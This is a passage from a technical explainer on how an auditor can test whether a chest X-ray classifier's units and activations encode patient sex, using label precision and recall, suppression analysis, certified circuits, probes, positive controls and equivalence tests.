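This is good evidence about what units are used for, but the hospital also asked what they encode. A unit in the last layer of the X-ray classifier contributes only to the scores for 14 conditions, so a description of its output could include an enlarged heart but never the patient's sex, even if its activation separated women from men perfectly.

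### How far the replies reach

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), the first large reply, tested whether the sparsity result holds beyond one model. It measured how many units each of 23 open models had to keep per token for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their units, with the share in Gemma 3 falling from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number of units needed still rose with model size in every family.

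| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Units needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The model that Tigges and colleagues tested also has a shared expert that processes every token, which they left untouched. When inneratom-ai included it, the share of units kept under the same rule rose from about 8% to about 18%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the units' apparent selectivity came from the mechanism that sends tokens to experts. Grouping the same tokens with k-means made the units look almost as selective. The reply does not repeat this check on the model from the original study.

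These figures weaken the claim that a short list of units explains each prediction, since nobody can inspect 286,000 units per token. They don't show that the units are polysemantic, because each one could still respond to only one concept. Inneratom-ai has not yet tested the 90% estimate.

That estimate depends heavily on definitions, as Cammarata acknowledges. Counting weaker activations increases the number of concepts a unit responds to, though most are related. A unit for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and an auditor could count these as one concept or three. In small samples of strong activations, Cammarata puts the share of units without arbitrary mixtures closer to 97%. Zhang and colleagues treat polysemanticity as relative to human vocabulary, because the inputs that activate a unit may form a concept for which people have no word. *Datasets Determine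 the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a reply to both Goodfire papers, argues that the choice of prompts also affects how interpretable a model appears. The BERT units whose apparent meaning changed between text collections are an example.

The auditor can avoid much of this argument because the law defines what counts as one concept. Whether "Titanic" and "steam engine" belong together makes no difference to the hospital. A unit that responds to enlarged hearts, and slightly more strongly in women, still encodes sex even though it responds mainly to one concept by any of these standards.

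Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in MLP units, at least in well-trained models that are close to full capacity. Linsefors argues that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and that the drawbacks of correcting the resulting errors would probably outweigh the benefits. Compression is also much more necessary in the residual stream. As further evidence, Linsefors notes that a method for splitting a model's weights into components yielded fewer working components than there were MLP units.

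If Linsefors is right, both sides could be partly correct, because autoencoders would be useful for the residual stream but unnecessary for MLP units. Other researchers disagree about the units. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) still start from the view that each unit's activation contributes to several features, depending on context. The dispute remains open, and Linsefors's argument can't settle it for a DenseNet X-ray network, which has no MLP blocks of this kind.

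### Which list the hospital's auditor should use

Little of this evidence comes from image classifiers, and none of the studies in the table used medical images.

| Study | Network | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Cammarata, retrained InceptionV1 | Image classifier | Units |
| Cammarata, 90% estimate | Language model | Units |
| Tigges and colleagues | Language model | Units, for strong activations |
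| Shone and Dunlap | Language models | Units, judged by their output |
| Fereidouni and colleagues | Language models | Features over entries of the layer-to-layer vector, with much mixing left |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | Artificial data | Probes over features |
| Bal | Artificial network and a small language model | Checking that features become active |

*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that, for the image classifier AlexNet, explanations based on units were less complete and harder to understand than those based on principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most. AlexNet is older than InceptionV1, so Cammarata's point about architecture may apply to it too.

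For the claim about sex, the auditor should start with the units, because the developer's statement is about their activations and using them doesn't require a second model that could lose information. With labels from patient records, the auditor can quickly compute the AUC of each of the 1,024 units. High values would refute the claim, but low values wouldn't confirm it, because the units together could still predict sex. Suppose each unit's average differs between women and men by a tenth of a standard deviation, and the units are otherwise independent and normally distributed. Each unit then has an AUC of only 0.53, but the best weighted sum of all 1,024 has an AUC of 0.99.

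The same is true of any list the auditor reads one entry at a time, so testing for a known attribute requires a probe on the whole layer. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that units chosen to detect harmful text usually performed worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Learned features are more useful for finding concepts the auditor hasn't thought to test for. *Position* argues for using autoencoders to discover unknown concepts. A hospital could use one to find implants, clothing or scanner markings that act as proxies for sex, and the auditor could then label and test these directly.

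If a developer offers an autoencoder's features f as evidence that sex is absent from a classifier, the auditor should also ask for the original activations h and run the same tests on h, f and the remainder h − ĥ. The features are computed from the activations, so they can't add information about sex, but they may lose a great deal of it.

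## Checking a unit's label, and what such checks can certify

A unit's label is a hypothesis, usually based on a few inputs that activate the unit strongly. To test it, an auditor needs inputs that weren't used to choose it. The auditor can use the label to predict the unit's activations on new inputs, create inputs that contain the concept, or change the unit's activation and see how the output changes. These tests measure different things, so a label can pass one and fail another.

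### Precision and recall of a label

Once the auditor has set a threshold above which a unit counts as active, two rates describe how well a label fits:

precision = P(concept present ∣ unit active)

recall = P(unit active ∣ concept present)

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives an example with a unit and six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The unit is active on the dogs and the cat.

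| Label | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A label that is too broad can score as well on precision as the right label, "pet", and one that is too narrow can score as well on recall. Oikarinen and colleagues use the two terms the other way round, because they treat the label as a prediction of the unit's activity. Comparing published figures therefore requires checking which definition each paper uses.

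Recall is crucial when someone treats a unit's inactivity as evidence that a concept is absent. Suppose half of 10,000 X-rays are of women, and a unit labelled "female" is active on 500 X-rays, all of women. Its precision is 1, but its recall is only 0.1. Of the 9,500 X-rays on which the unit is inactive, 4,500 (47%) are of women, so its inactivity is almost no evidence that a patient is a man.

A developer who argues instead that a unit labelled "enlarged heart" has nothing to do with sex needs the label to cover everything the unit responds to, a property Feldhus and Kopf call coverage. Precision then has to be high for weak activations as well as strong ones. Even then, the unit may respond more strongly to women's enlarged hearts than to men's.

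The usual check is to show people the examples that activate a unit most strongly and ask whether the label fits, which measures precision but not recall. *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (2024), by contrast, argued that work on labels mostly measured recall and neglected precision, so which measure is neglected depends on the methods in question. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) recommends checking recall for learned features, because a feature can miss cases that its label covers.

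Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how often features fail to activate on texts similar to their examples. They gave a language model 15 texts that activated a feature, asked it for ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new texts activated the feature. Of 1,347 features with high interpretability scores, 82 were active on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth. Human raters judged 79% of the texts that failed to activate a feature to be indistinguishable from its real examples. They judged the same of 83% of other real examples. Poor recall was uncommon, but readers could not detect it from a feature's examples. The team had excluded nearly 80% of the features it sampled, including rare ones, so the rate may differ among those.

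Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 ways of scoring labels by removing half of a correct label's positive cases, or adding as many false ones, and checking whether the score fell. Only five passed reliably, including IoU and correlation. AUC failed, mainly because it handles rare concepts badly. If a unit is active on exactly the 10 cats among 1,000 images, and 5 of them are black, changing its label from "cat" to "black cat" halves the IoU but lowers the AUC only from 1 to 0.997. This weakness matters less for sex, because about half of patients are women and the auditor wants to measure how well a unit separates two groups, not choose a label for it.

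### Predicting activations on new inputs

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a typical prediction test for learned features in a language model. One language model writes a one-sentence description from examples of strong and weak activations. A second model reads only the description and a passage from a separate set of articles, then estimates whether the feature is active in that passage. The description's score is the AUC of these estimates.

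The inactive passages include random ones and harder ones that activate a feature with a similar direction. An auditor of the X-ray classifier also needs hard cases. The label "breast implant" could score well on random X-rays even if the unit responded to any breast tissue, and only X-rays of women without implants would reveal the mistake.

### Creating inputs that contain the concept

The method of Ji and colleagues, which checks names against generated images, has three steps:

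1. Select: keep a unit only if its 99th-percentile activation is more than ten times its median, then take its 20 strongest images.
2. Hypothesise: group these images and choose the two concepts from a list that best match each group.
3. Verify: have an image generator draw each concept, and measure the share of these pictures on which the unit exceeds its threshold for the top 1% of real images. This share is the activation rate. Discard concepts with below-average rates.

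The images that most strongly activated unit 162, in the second-to-last layer of the image network ResNet-18, suggested two labels, "curly dense coat" and "small round beards". The unit's activation rate was 0.98 for the coat and 0.26 for the beards, so Ji and colleagues consider the beard label probably wrong.

An activation rate of 0.26 may still reflect a real response, since the unit exceeds the same threshold on only 1% of real images. Generated pictures of unrelated things would be a fairer comparison. Discarding a weak concept does little harm when the aim is to find a unit's best name, but an auditor who discarded "woman" at 0.26 could lose the evidence the audit was meant to find.

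The selection step is even riskier. If a unit's activation is 2 for every woman and 1 for every man, the 99th percentile of its activations is at most twice the median. The method would therefore discard the unit before naming it, even though its activation identifies every patient's sex.

In ResNet-50, the concepts that remained after all three steps had an average activation rate of 86%, compared with 58% for CLIP-Dissect's concepts. Some of that difference comes from discarding poor concepts before averaging. Without verification, the average was 73%, still clearly higher than CLIP-Dissect's.

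The activation rate measures recall on generated images but not precision. The label "cat" could score close to 1 for a unit that responds equally to cats and cars. This is why Oikarinen and colleagues warn that tests based on generated inputs favour labels that are too narrow.

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) scores a label by the unit's average activation on generated images, rescaled so that the worst label on the list gets 0 and the best gets 1. A perfect score therefore means only that no other label on the list scored higher.

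Generated images also work less well for unusual kinds of picture. Ji and colleagues' average rate was 75% on a network trained on satellite images, compared with 84% on one trained on ordinary scenes. A general image generator may do no better with chest X-rays, so the hospital should test labels on real X-rays with patient records wherever it can.

### Switching a unit off or on

Unit 39 in ResNet-50 responds mainly to cats' eyes, and when Ji and colleagues switched it off, accuracy fell mostly for cat categories. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a test for language models that turns a feature up instead of off. The tester holds a learned feature at a high value while the model writes, then does the same with two random features. A language model acting as judge then has to pick the texts that match the learned feature's description. Guessing would be right one time in three.

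These interventions test what a unit does to the output, so they miss an attribute that the unit encodes but the network doesn't use. *FADE* (2025) therefore combines such a test with three tests of what activates a unit. It reports that relying on a single measure often gives an incomplete or misleading description.

### Units that respond to what is missing

A concept can also matter by lowering a unit's activation. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, define an encoded absence as a case in which adding a concept to an input reduces a unit's activation. This can happen when the unit has a negative weight from a detector of the concept and something else keeps it active. Suppose a unit computes

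max(0, 3 × enlarged heart − 3 × breast tissue)

where each detector is either 0 or 1, and the one for breast tissue is active only for women.

| Patient | Heart's contribution | Breast tissue's contribution | Sum | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man, enlarged heart | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Woman, enlarged heart | 3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| Man, normal heart | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Woman, normal heart | 0 | −3 | −3 | 0 |

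The images that activate the unit most strongly all show enlarged hearts. None shows breast tissue, because breast tissue switches the unit off. The label "enlarged heart" has a precision of 1, but its recall is 1 for men and 0 for women. A disease score that relied on this unit would miss enlarged hearts in women, and the auditor would discover this by computing recall separately for each sex.

Ordinary attribution misses the suppression too. Attribution methods estimate how much each part of an input contributed to an output, and researchers usually apply them to the class the network predicted. On the X-ray of a man with an enlarged heart, breast tissue contributes −3 × 0 = 0, so the attribution highlights only the heart.

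Hesse and colleagues propose non-target attribution, which computes the contributions to one class using images from other classes. The same method works for a unit. In the example, breast tissue contributes −3 on a woman's X-ray. They also reverse feature visualisation by searching for the image that gives the unit its lowest value before the cut-off at zero. In the example, that image would contain breast tissue and a heart of normal size. Neither method protects against a dishonest owner, who can alter a network so that its visual explanations mislead.

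Hesse and colleagues tested whether such images suppress units. They took the 100 images that most strongly activated each channel in the last layer before the classifier, pasted a small patch into a corner of each, and measured the average activation again.

| Patch added | VGG19 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.98 | 0.18 |
| Random | 2.68 | 0.16 |
| From the most activating images | 3.88 | 0.25 |
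| From the least activating images | 0.94 | 0.03 |

The least activating patches lowered activation far more than random patches did, which is good evidence that suppression is common in these networks. Patches showing concepts that follow NOT in Mu and Andreas's formulas had almost the same effect as random patches. NOT there means that a unit's active areas don't overlap with the concept, which doesn't show that the concept suppresses the unit.

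Suppression can also remain after an attempt to remove a bias. Hesse and colleagues trained networks on images of skin lesions in which every benign lesion had a colourful patch and no malignant one did. A standard remedy penalises a network for using the patch as evidence that a lesion is benign. The network trained with this penalty recognised 88% of malignant lesions without a patch but only 17% of those with one, so it still treated the patch's absence as a sign of malignancy.

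Penalising this use of the patch as well raised the 17% to 43%. Adding a patch still halved the share of malignant lesions the network detected, so much of its dependence on the patch remained. Hesse and colleagues nevertheless regard the network as largely free of the bias, because its accuracy on images without patches matched that of a network trained on unbiased data.

To catch units that a protected attribute suppresses, the auditor should rank units by how far their AUC for "female" is above or below 0.5.

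### How many examples a label needs

Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, calculate how far a measured rate may lie from the true one. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error is no larger than

√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

Here n is the number of inputs that contain the concept when estimating recall, and the number that activate the unit when estimating precision. If 5,000 of 10,000 randomly sampled X-rays are of women, the auditor can estimate the recall of "female" to within 0.02 at 95% confidence. For a type of implant that appears in only 10 of the X-rays, the margin is 0.43, which makes the estimate almost useless. An auditor who suspects a rare proxy for sex therefore needs to collect extra examples of it.

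Yan and colleagues also offer a guarantee for the label itself. They resample the image collection 100 times, name the unit each time, and collect the most frequent names into a set until the set accounts for 95 of the 100 runs. They give a lower bound on the probability that this set contains the right concept. The bound assumes that the right concept is among the candidates and fits the unit better than any other by some margin. The proof also treats the runs as independent, although they all resample the same images, so the stated probability is best taken as approximate.

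### Certified Circuits

Other guarantees concern groups of units. A circuit is a part of a network that is supposed to carry out a particular task, such as recognising crocodiles. Algorithms find one by scoring units on a concept dataset, here a set of crocodile pictures, and keeping those with the highest scores. Changing a few pictures can change the result. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, measure which choices are stable:

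1. Delete each picture with probability 0.6 and run the algorithm on the rest.
2. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often the algorithm selects each unit.
3. Certify a unit as "in" if its selection probability is above 95%, and as "out" if it is below 5%, allowing for sampling error. Abstain on the others.

The number of pictures that can change without affecting the guarantee is

r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

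where τ is the 95% threshold, p is the deletion probability, and the brackets mean rounding down. With these settings, r is 1. Adding, removing or replacing one picture can affect only the 40% of runs that keep it, so a selection probability above 95% stays above 55%. Larger guarantees require more deletion. To allow five changes at the same threshold, p would have to be about 0.89.

Anani and colleagues' theorem states, at 99.9% confidence, that the certified decision itself will not change. The formula supports only the weaker claim that most runs will still agree with the decision. For example, if the algorithm selects a unit on every run except those that include one particular extra picture, adding that picture can lower the unit's selection probability from 100% to 60%, and the method's own rule then changes the decision from "in" to an abstention.

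The method seems useful for finding accidental associations. In the circuit for digital watches, many of the units the method abstained on responded to hands and wrists. On ImageNet, certified circuits classified 95% of their own class's images correctly, compared with 83% for ordinary circuits, and kept about half as many units. These scores overstate the accuracy of both kinds of circuit because they use only images of the circuit's own class, so a circuit that labelled every image "crocodile" would score 100% for crocodiles.

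A certificate of "out" establishes that an algorithm reliably leaves a unit out of a circuit, but the unit may still encode the concept. Suppose the algorithm keeps the 300 units with the highest average activation on women's X-rays. If 400 other units averaged 5 for everyone, a unit whose value is 1 for women and 0 for men would be certified "out" even though it separates the sexes perfectly.

### The price of a claim about mechanism

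He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, ask how many interventions it takes to establish a claim about a network's internal workings. They define a certificate as a procedure that wrongly asserts a claim with probability at most α. If the procedure is sure to assert the claim eventually when it is true, the average number of interventions it needs is at least

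ln(1/α) / D*

D* measures the average information each intervention gives for distinguishing the actual network from the most similar one in which the claim is false.

Many of their tests concern attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between words. They replace the outputs of a few heads with those from a different prompt and check whether the model's answer changes to match that prompt. Suppose we want to certify, with α = 0.05, that a particular set of heads succeeds more than 90% of the time. If the true rate is 99%, this takes at least 42 interventions on average. If the true rate is 92%, it takes about 1,260, and if it is exactly 90%, no number is enough.

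The usual alternative is a plug-in estimate, which measures the success rate on a fixed batch of prompts and treats it as the true rate. In GPT-2 models, He, Wu and colleagues tested claims that were false by half a percentage point. Using plug-in estimates, they accepted these claims 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. Using the certificate, they accepted none in 3,600 audits. Part of the difference arises because the plug-in method tries many sets of heads and accepts the claim if any set passes, so a false claim has many chances to pass by luck.

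The team also audited seven newer language models and certified 220 of 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions each. Almost all the claims were that some set of at most a given number of heads was enough for a task, which can be proved by finding one such set. Proving that no smaller set is enough requires ruling out every smaller set. This took about 1,000 interventions for all single heads and 100,000 to 300,000 for all pairs.

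Ruling out smaller sets comes closest to a claim of absence, but it shows only that no single head or pair carries the answer more than 90% of the time. A pair could still carry it 89% of the time, or a larger group could always carry it. The result also covers only one task's answer, not everything the heads encode.

He, Wu and colleagues' theorem implies that no finite experiment can certify strict absence. Even if a layer's activations are independent of sex, there are other possible networks in which the layer's activations depend on sex by an arbitrarily small amount. The distance to the nearest network that would falsify the claim of absence is therefore zero, and so is D*. An auditor can at best certify that the dependence is smaller than some stated amount.

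## Measuring whether the attribute can be read from the activations

An auditor has to test all of a layer's units together, because differences too small to notice in any one unit can add up, as in the earlier example with 1,024 units.

Suppose a layer has 100 independent, normally distributed units, and each one's average is 0.2 standard deviations higher in women than in men. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, give the best possible AUC for two normally distributed groups with the same spread:

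AUC = Φ(s/√2)

Here s is the distance between the groups' averages in standard deviations, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. For a single unit, s is 0.2 and the AUC is 0.556. The sum of all 100 activations has a group difference in averages of 100 × 0.2 = 20 and a standard deviation of √100 = 10, so its s is 2 and its AUC is 0.921.

Real units are rarely independent, and correlation between them can lower or raise the best AUC. If every pair of units in the example has a correlation of 0.1, the best AUC falls to 0.67. But if, with the same correlations, half the units are higher in women and the other half are lower by the same amount, subtracting one half from the other cancels the variation they share, and the AUC rises to 0.93. The single-unit AUCs are the same in both cases except for the direction of each difference.

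Plots of a layer can mislead in the same way. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, examined six networks trained on chest X-rays and radiology reports. They plotted each network's activations along the two directions of greatest variation, coloured the points by sex, race and age, and saw no pattern. The average activations for women and men differed by a small amount spread over many entries. Yet probes predicted sex from the activations of all six networks with an AUC of at least 0.86.

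### Running a probe

A sound test of the hospital's classifier has five steps:

1. Divide the patients, not the X-rays, into training and test groups.
2. Choose the layers to test, and decide how to turn each layer's output into one list of numbers per patient.
3. Train a linear probe and at least one nonlinear probe on the training patients.
4. Repeat the whole procedure with shuffled labels.
5. Report the AUC on the test patients with an interval.

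The first step matters because many patients have several X-rays. If one is in the training set and another in the test set, a probe can recognise the patient's build and output the sex it learned for that patient. For recordings of brain activity, *Pretrained, Frozen, Still Leaking* (Tai, 2026) matches the split to the claim being tested. Testing whether activations reveal an attribute of new people requires people who weren't in the training data, whereas testing whether they can identify a known person requires that person to be in the reference set. Any rescaling of the activations should also be based only on the training patients.

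The last layer is the natural place to start, but failing to find the attribute there does not show that it is absent from earlier layers. Summarizing a layer can also lose information. Sharma averaged the activations over all positions in the image, which would hide an attribute that affects where a unit responds but not how strongly it responds on average.

To estimate how well a probe would do by chance, the auditor randomly shuffles the sex labels among patients, retrains the probe, and repeats this many times. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) used 200 repetitions for a probe on language models. If none of 200 probes trained on shuffled labels does as well as the real one, the chance of such a result without any real signal is about 1 in 200.

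Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a related check for probes that predict the grammatical role of words. They gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so a probe could learn the labels only by memorising words. Barez and colleagues give the resulting measure:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the random task

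A probe that scores 95% on the real task and 90% on the random one has a selectivity of only 5 points, so its success may reflect memorization more than information in the activations. The equivalent random task for X-rays is to toss a coin for each patient and label all of that patient's images with the result. If the data are properly split by patient, no probe can predict the test patients' coin tosses better than chance, so if one does, the split has failed.

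For the interval, Hai and Li use the exact standard deviation of the AUC when the score has no relation to the attribute:

σ₀ = √((n₁ + n₀ + 1) / (12 n₁ n₀))

where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of women and men in the test set. With 1,000 of each, σ₀ is 0.013. The formula assumes one fixed probe and one separate test set. Auditors often use cross-validation instead, in which each part of the data serves as the test set in turn, and this makes the AUC vary more. In simulations with no signal, Hai and Li found that the standard deviation was usually 1.20 to 1.31 times σ₀, so they use 1.4σ₀ to be safe. Repeating the cross-validation five times on the same data and treating the results as independent was much worse. It produced false alarms in 22–37% of cases when the intended rate was 5%.

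### Information relative to a predictor

An attribute can be easy for one kind of probe to read and impossible for another. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, make this precise by defining information relative to a class V of predictors. For activations H and attribute Z, it is

I_V(H → Z) = L_V(Z) − L_V(Z ∣ H)

L_V(Z) is the lowest average loss that any predictor in V can reach without the activations, and L_V(Z ∣ H) is the lowest it can reach with them. The loss for one patient is the negative log of the probability the predictor gave to the patient's actual sex. If V contains every possible predictor, the difference L_V(Z) − L_V(Z ∣ H) is the ordinary mutual information between H and Z, which is zero only if H and Z are independent.

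In the earlier example of a layer with two units, where a patient is a woman when the product of the activations is positive, the best linear predictor assigns every patient a 50% probability of being a woman. Its loss is one bit with or without the activations, so the layer holds zero bits about sex relative to linear predictors. Relative to predictors that can multiply the activations, it holds the full one bit needed to determine sex.

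Under this definition, computation can create information, whereas it can never increase ordinary mutual information. If the next layer contains a unit that computes the product, a linear probe will fail on one layer and succeed perfectly on the next. An auditor who finds nothing with a linear probe therefore has a reason to test later layers as well as earlier ones.

Xu and colleagues also bound the error from using a finite sample. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the estimate from N patients is wrong by at most

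4R + 2B√(2 ln(1/δ)/N)

Here B limits the size of the log-probabilities, and R measures how easily the class V can fit random noise, so it is larger for more flexible probes. If the probe never gives a probability below 5%, B is about 3. With 10,000 patients and 95% confidence, the second term alone is then 0.16, compared with ln 2 = 0.69 for complete knowledge of a patient's sex. Reducing that term to 0.01 would take about 2.7 million patients. Real errors are usually smaller than this worst-case bound, but it shows why a failed probe is evidence only about the class of predictors and the sample size tested.

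Results from Sourget and colleagues show how much the choice of probe can matter. They tested networks with a linear probe, a nearest-neighbour probe (which guesses from the most similar patients), and a neural network with one hidden layer. The table shows some of the AUCs.

| Network and attribute | Linear | Nearest neighbours | Small neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedCLIP, sex | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.94 |
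| CheXzero, sex | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| MedImageInsight, sex | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| Biovil, race | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| CXR-CLIP, race | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.80 |

An auditor who used only a linear probe on MedCLIP would have reported a faint trace of sex, and one who used only nearest neighbours on CXR-CLIP would have reported almost no trace of race. Both would have greatly underestimated how well the attribute can be read from the activations. Some of the differences between probes may reflect how well each was trained rather than how the network stores the attribute, since an AUC of 0.45 is worse than guessing. Either way, the highest reliable AUC is the one that matters to the hospital, and a low AUC from a single probe is weak evidence that the attribute is absent.

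Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained networks to predict either a tweet's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user. They used adversarial training to hide the writer's race, gender or age. In this method, a second network, the adversary, learns to predict the attribute from the main network's activations, while the main network learns to make the adversary fail.

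This appeared to work, because the adversary predicted race from the sentiment classifier's activations with 49.0% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the main network and trained a new probe with the same architecture as the adversary on the same tweets. The probe reached 56.0% accuracy, and 59.7% on tweets not used in the adversarial training.

| Main task | Attribute | Fresh probe without adversarial training | Fresh probe after it |
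|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

The adversary and the fresh probe came from the same class of predictors, so the adversary's failure didn't even show that other predictors in its own class would fail. The likely reason is that the main network was trained only against the current adversary at each step, whereas the probe could be trained for as long as needed on activations that no longer changed. Larger adversaries and groups of adversaries reduced the leak in some settings, but none removed it in every setting.

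The figures for race are more convincing than those for gender and age. The gender and age data came from only 436 people, and Elazar and Goldberg describe splitting the data by tweet rather than by person, so the same person's tweets could appear in both training and testing. Some of the fresh probe's success may therefore come from recognising individual writers. The race labels, however, were themselves predicted from location and wording.

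On three standard fairness datasets, Xu and colleagues trained activations to hide an attribute from one class of neural networks, then tested whether other classes could recover it. The protection usually held against the class used in training but failed against the others. A developer who offers an adversary's failure as proof that the attribute is absent should therefore expect the auditor to train new probes, including kinds the developer didn't use.

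### Making "nothing found" informative

If the auditor tries several probes on several layers of the hospital's classifier and none predicts sex better than chance, sex may be absent from the activations, or the test may have been broken or too weak to detect it.

A positive control guards against a broken test. Kim, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *The Mask Is Not the Model*, checked whether later words influence how language models process earlier ones, which should not happen. Three models appeared free of this fault. But when the team planted 24 faults in each model, the test detected none. The models had loaded incorrectly and gave identical outputs whatever the input, so the test could not have detected a fault. The team now accepts a clean result only if the control succeeds on the same loaded copy of the model.

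For the X-ray classifier, the auditor could add a faint mark to the corner of every woman's X-ray, run the images through the network, and check that the probes can now tell women from men. This tests every step from loading the model to scoring the probe. Shifting the women's activations directly by a known amount is easier and shows how small a difference the probe can detect, but it wouldn't reveal a model whose activations don't depend on its input.

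Ferrara combined several of these safeguards to test whether eight language models could report that someone had altered their internal computation. Their answers separated altered runs from unaltered ones with an AUC of about 0.5007. To rule out a broken test, Ferrara ran the same procedure on a model fine-tuned to report such changes, and it classified all 100 altered and all 100 unaltered runs correctly. In two of the eight models, a linear probe on the activations detected the changes with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy. The activations therefore contained information that the models' answers didn't, which is a good reason not to accept a model's answers as evidence about its activations.

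Positive controls aren't enough if the planted signal is much stronger than the real one might be. *Not all generalisation failures can be bought back* (2026) describes an analysis of individual people's physiological responses in which every control passed and no effect appeared. A later calculation showed that 30 trials per person were too few to detect any plausible effect.

The auditor should therefore work out the smallest effect the test could have found. A common rule, which *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) uses, is 2.8 times the standard error. An estimate has to be 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant at the 5% level, and a further 0.84 gives it an 80% chance of getting there. Applying the rule to σ₀ gives these figures for a single test set:

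| Test patients | σ₀ | Smallest AUC with an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 50 women, 50 men | 0.058 | 0.66 |
| 250 women, 250 men | 0.026 | 0.57 |
| 1,000 women, 1,000 men | 0.013 | 0.54 |
| 10,000 women, 10,000 men | 0.004 | 0.51 |

The table describes the probe the auditor trained, which may be far from the best one. A large test set can't make up for too few training patients. In the 100-unit example, suppose the auditor weights each unit by the difference between its averages for 50 women and 50 men. Random errors in those averages reduce the expected AUC from 0.921 to about 0.84. If the layer also has 924 units that carry no information, as a layer of 1,024 might, the AUC drops to about 0.66. Training on 5,000 women and 5,000 men instead raises it to 0.91.

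A non-significant result alone can't establish absence, even in a large audit. As *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains, a p-value of 0.30 may only mean that the study was too small. In an equivalence test, the auditor first states how large an effect would matter, then presumes an effect at least that large unless the data rule it out. At the 5% level, the data rule it out if the whole 90% confidence interval lies within the stated margin.

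Suppose the hospital decides that an AUC between 0.45 and 0.55 is close enough to chance, and the probe scores 0.505. With 1,000 women and 1,000 men in the test set, the 90% interval is roughly 0.48 to 0.53, so the classifier passes. With 50 of each, the interval widens to roughly 0.41 to 0.60 and the classifier fails, although an ordinary significance test would not detect a difference from chance in either case.

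The hospital has to set the margin before anyone sees the results. Otherwise the auditor could choose the narrowest margin that contains the interval. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* derives its margins from the data in this way, but describes them as bounds on the effects it can exclude, not as proof of equivalence. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) uses the term "bounded absence" for a similar probe result. Its interval ran from −0.334 to 0.139 standard deviations, so it concludes that any effect is below 0.4 standard deviations with that instrument and sample size. An audit report could use the same wording, but the hospital would need a tighter bound. If women and men differed by 0.4 standard deviations along some direction, the AUC would be 0.61.

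An average can also hide a strong signal in a few patients. Hai and Li consider the case in which only a share α of inputs carries any sign of the attribute. If the sign is unmistakable where it occurs, the best overall AUC is

AUC = 1/2 + α(2 − α)/2

If one X-ray in twenty reveals the patient's sex beyond doubt and the rest contain no information about it, the AUC is only 0.549, which is inside the hospital's margin. A more flexible probe wouldn't help, because there is nothing more to detect in the other 19 images. The auditor should therefore also check the patients about whom the probe is most confident. In this example, the highest-scoring 2.5% would all be women, so their sex would no longer be private.

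### Age, race and sex in three encoders

Askari and Golnari applied much of this procedure to three image encoders: BiomedCLIP, trained on biomedical images and their captions; RAD-DINO, trained on radiology images; and DINOv2, trained on general images. For each encoder, they averaged the activations over all of a patient's X-rays and trained linear probes on 15,000 patients from CheXpert, with separate patients for training and testing. The table gives the AUC, averaged over the groups within each attribute.

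| Encoder | Age group | Race | Sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| DINOv2 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| RAD-DINO | 0.90 | 0.78 | 1.00 |

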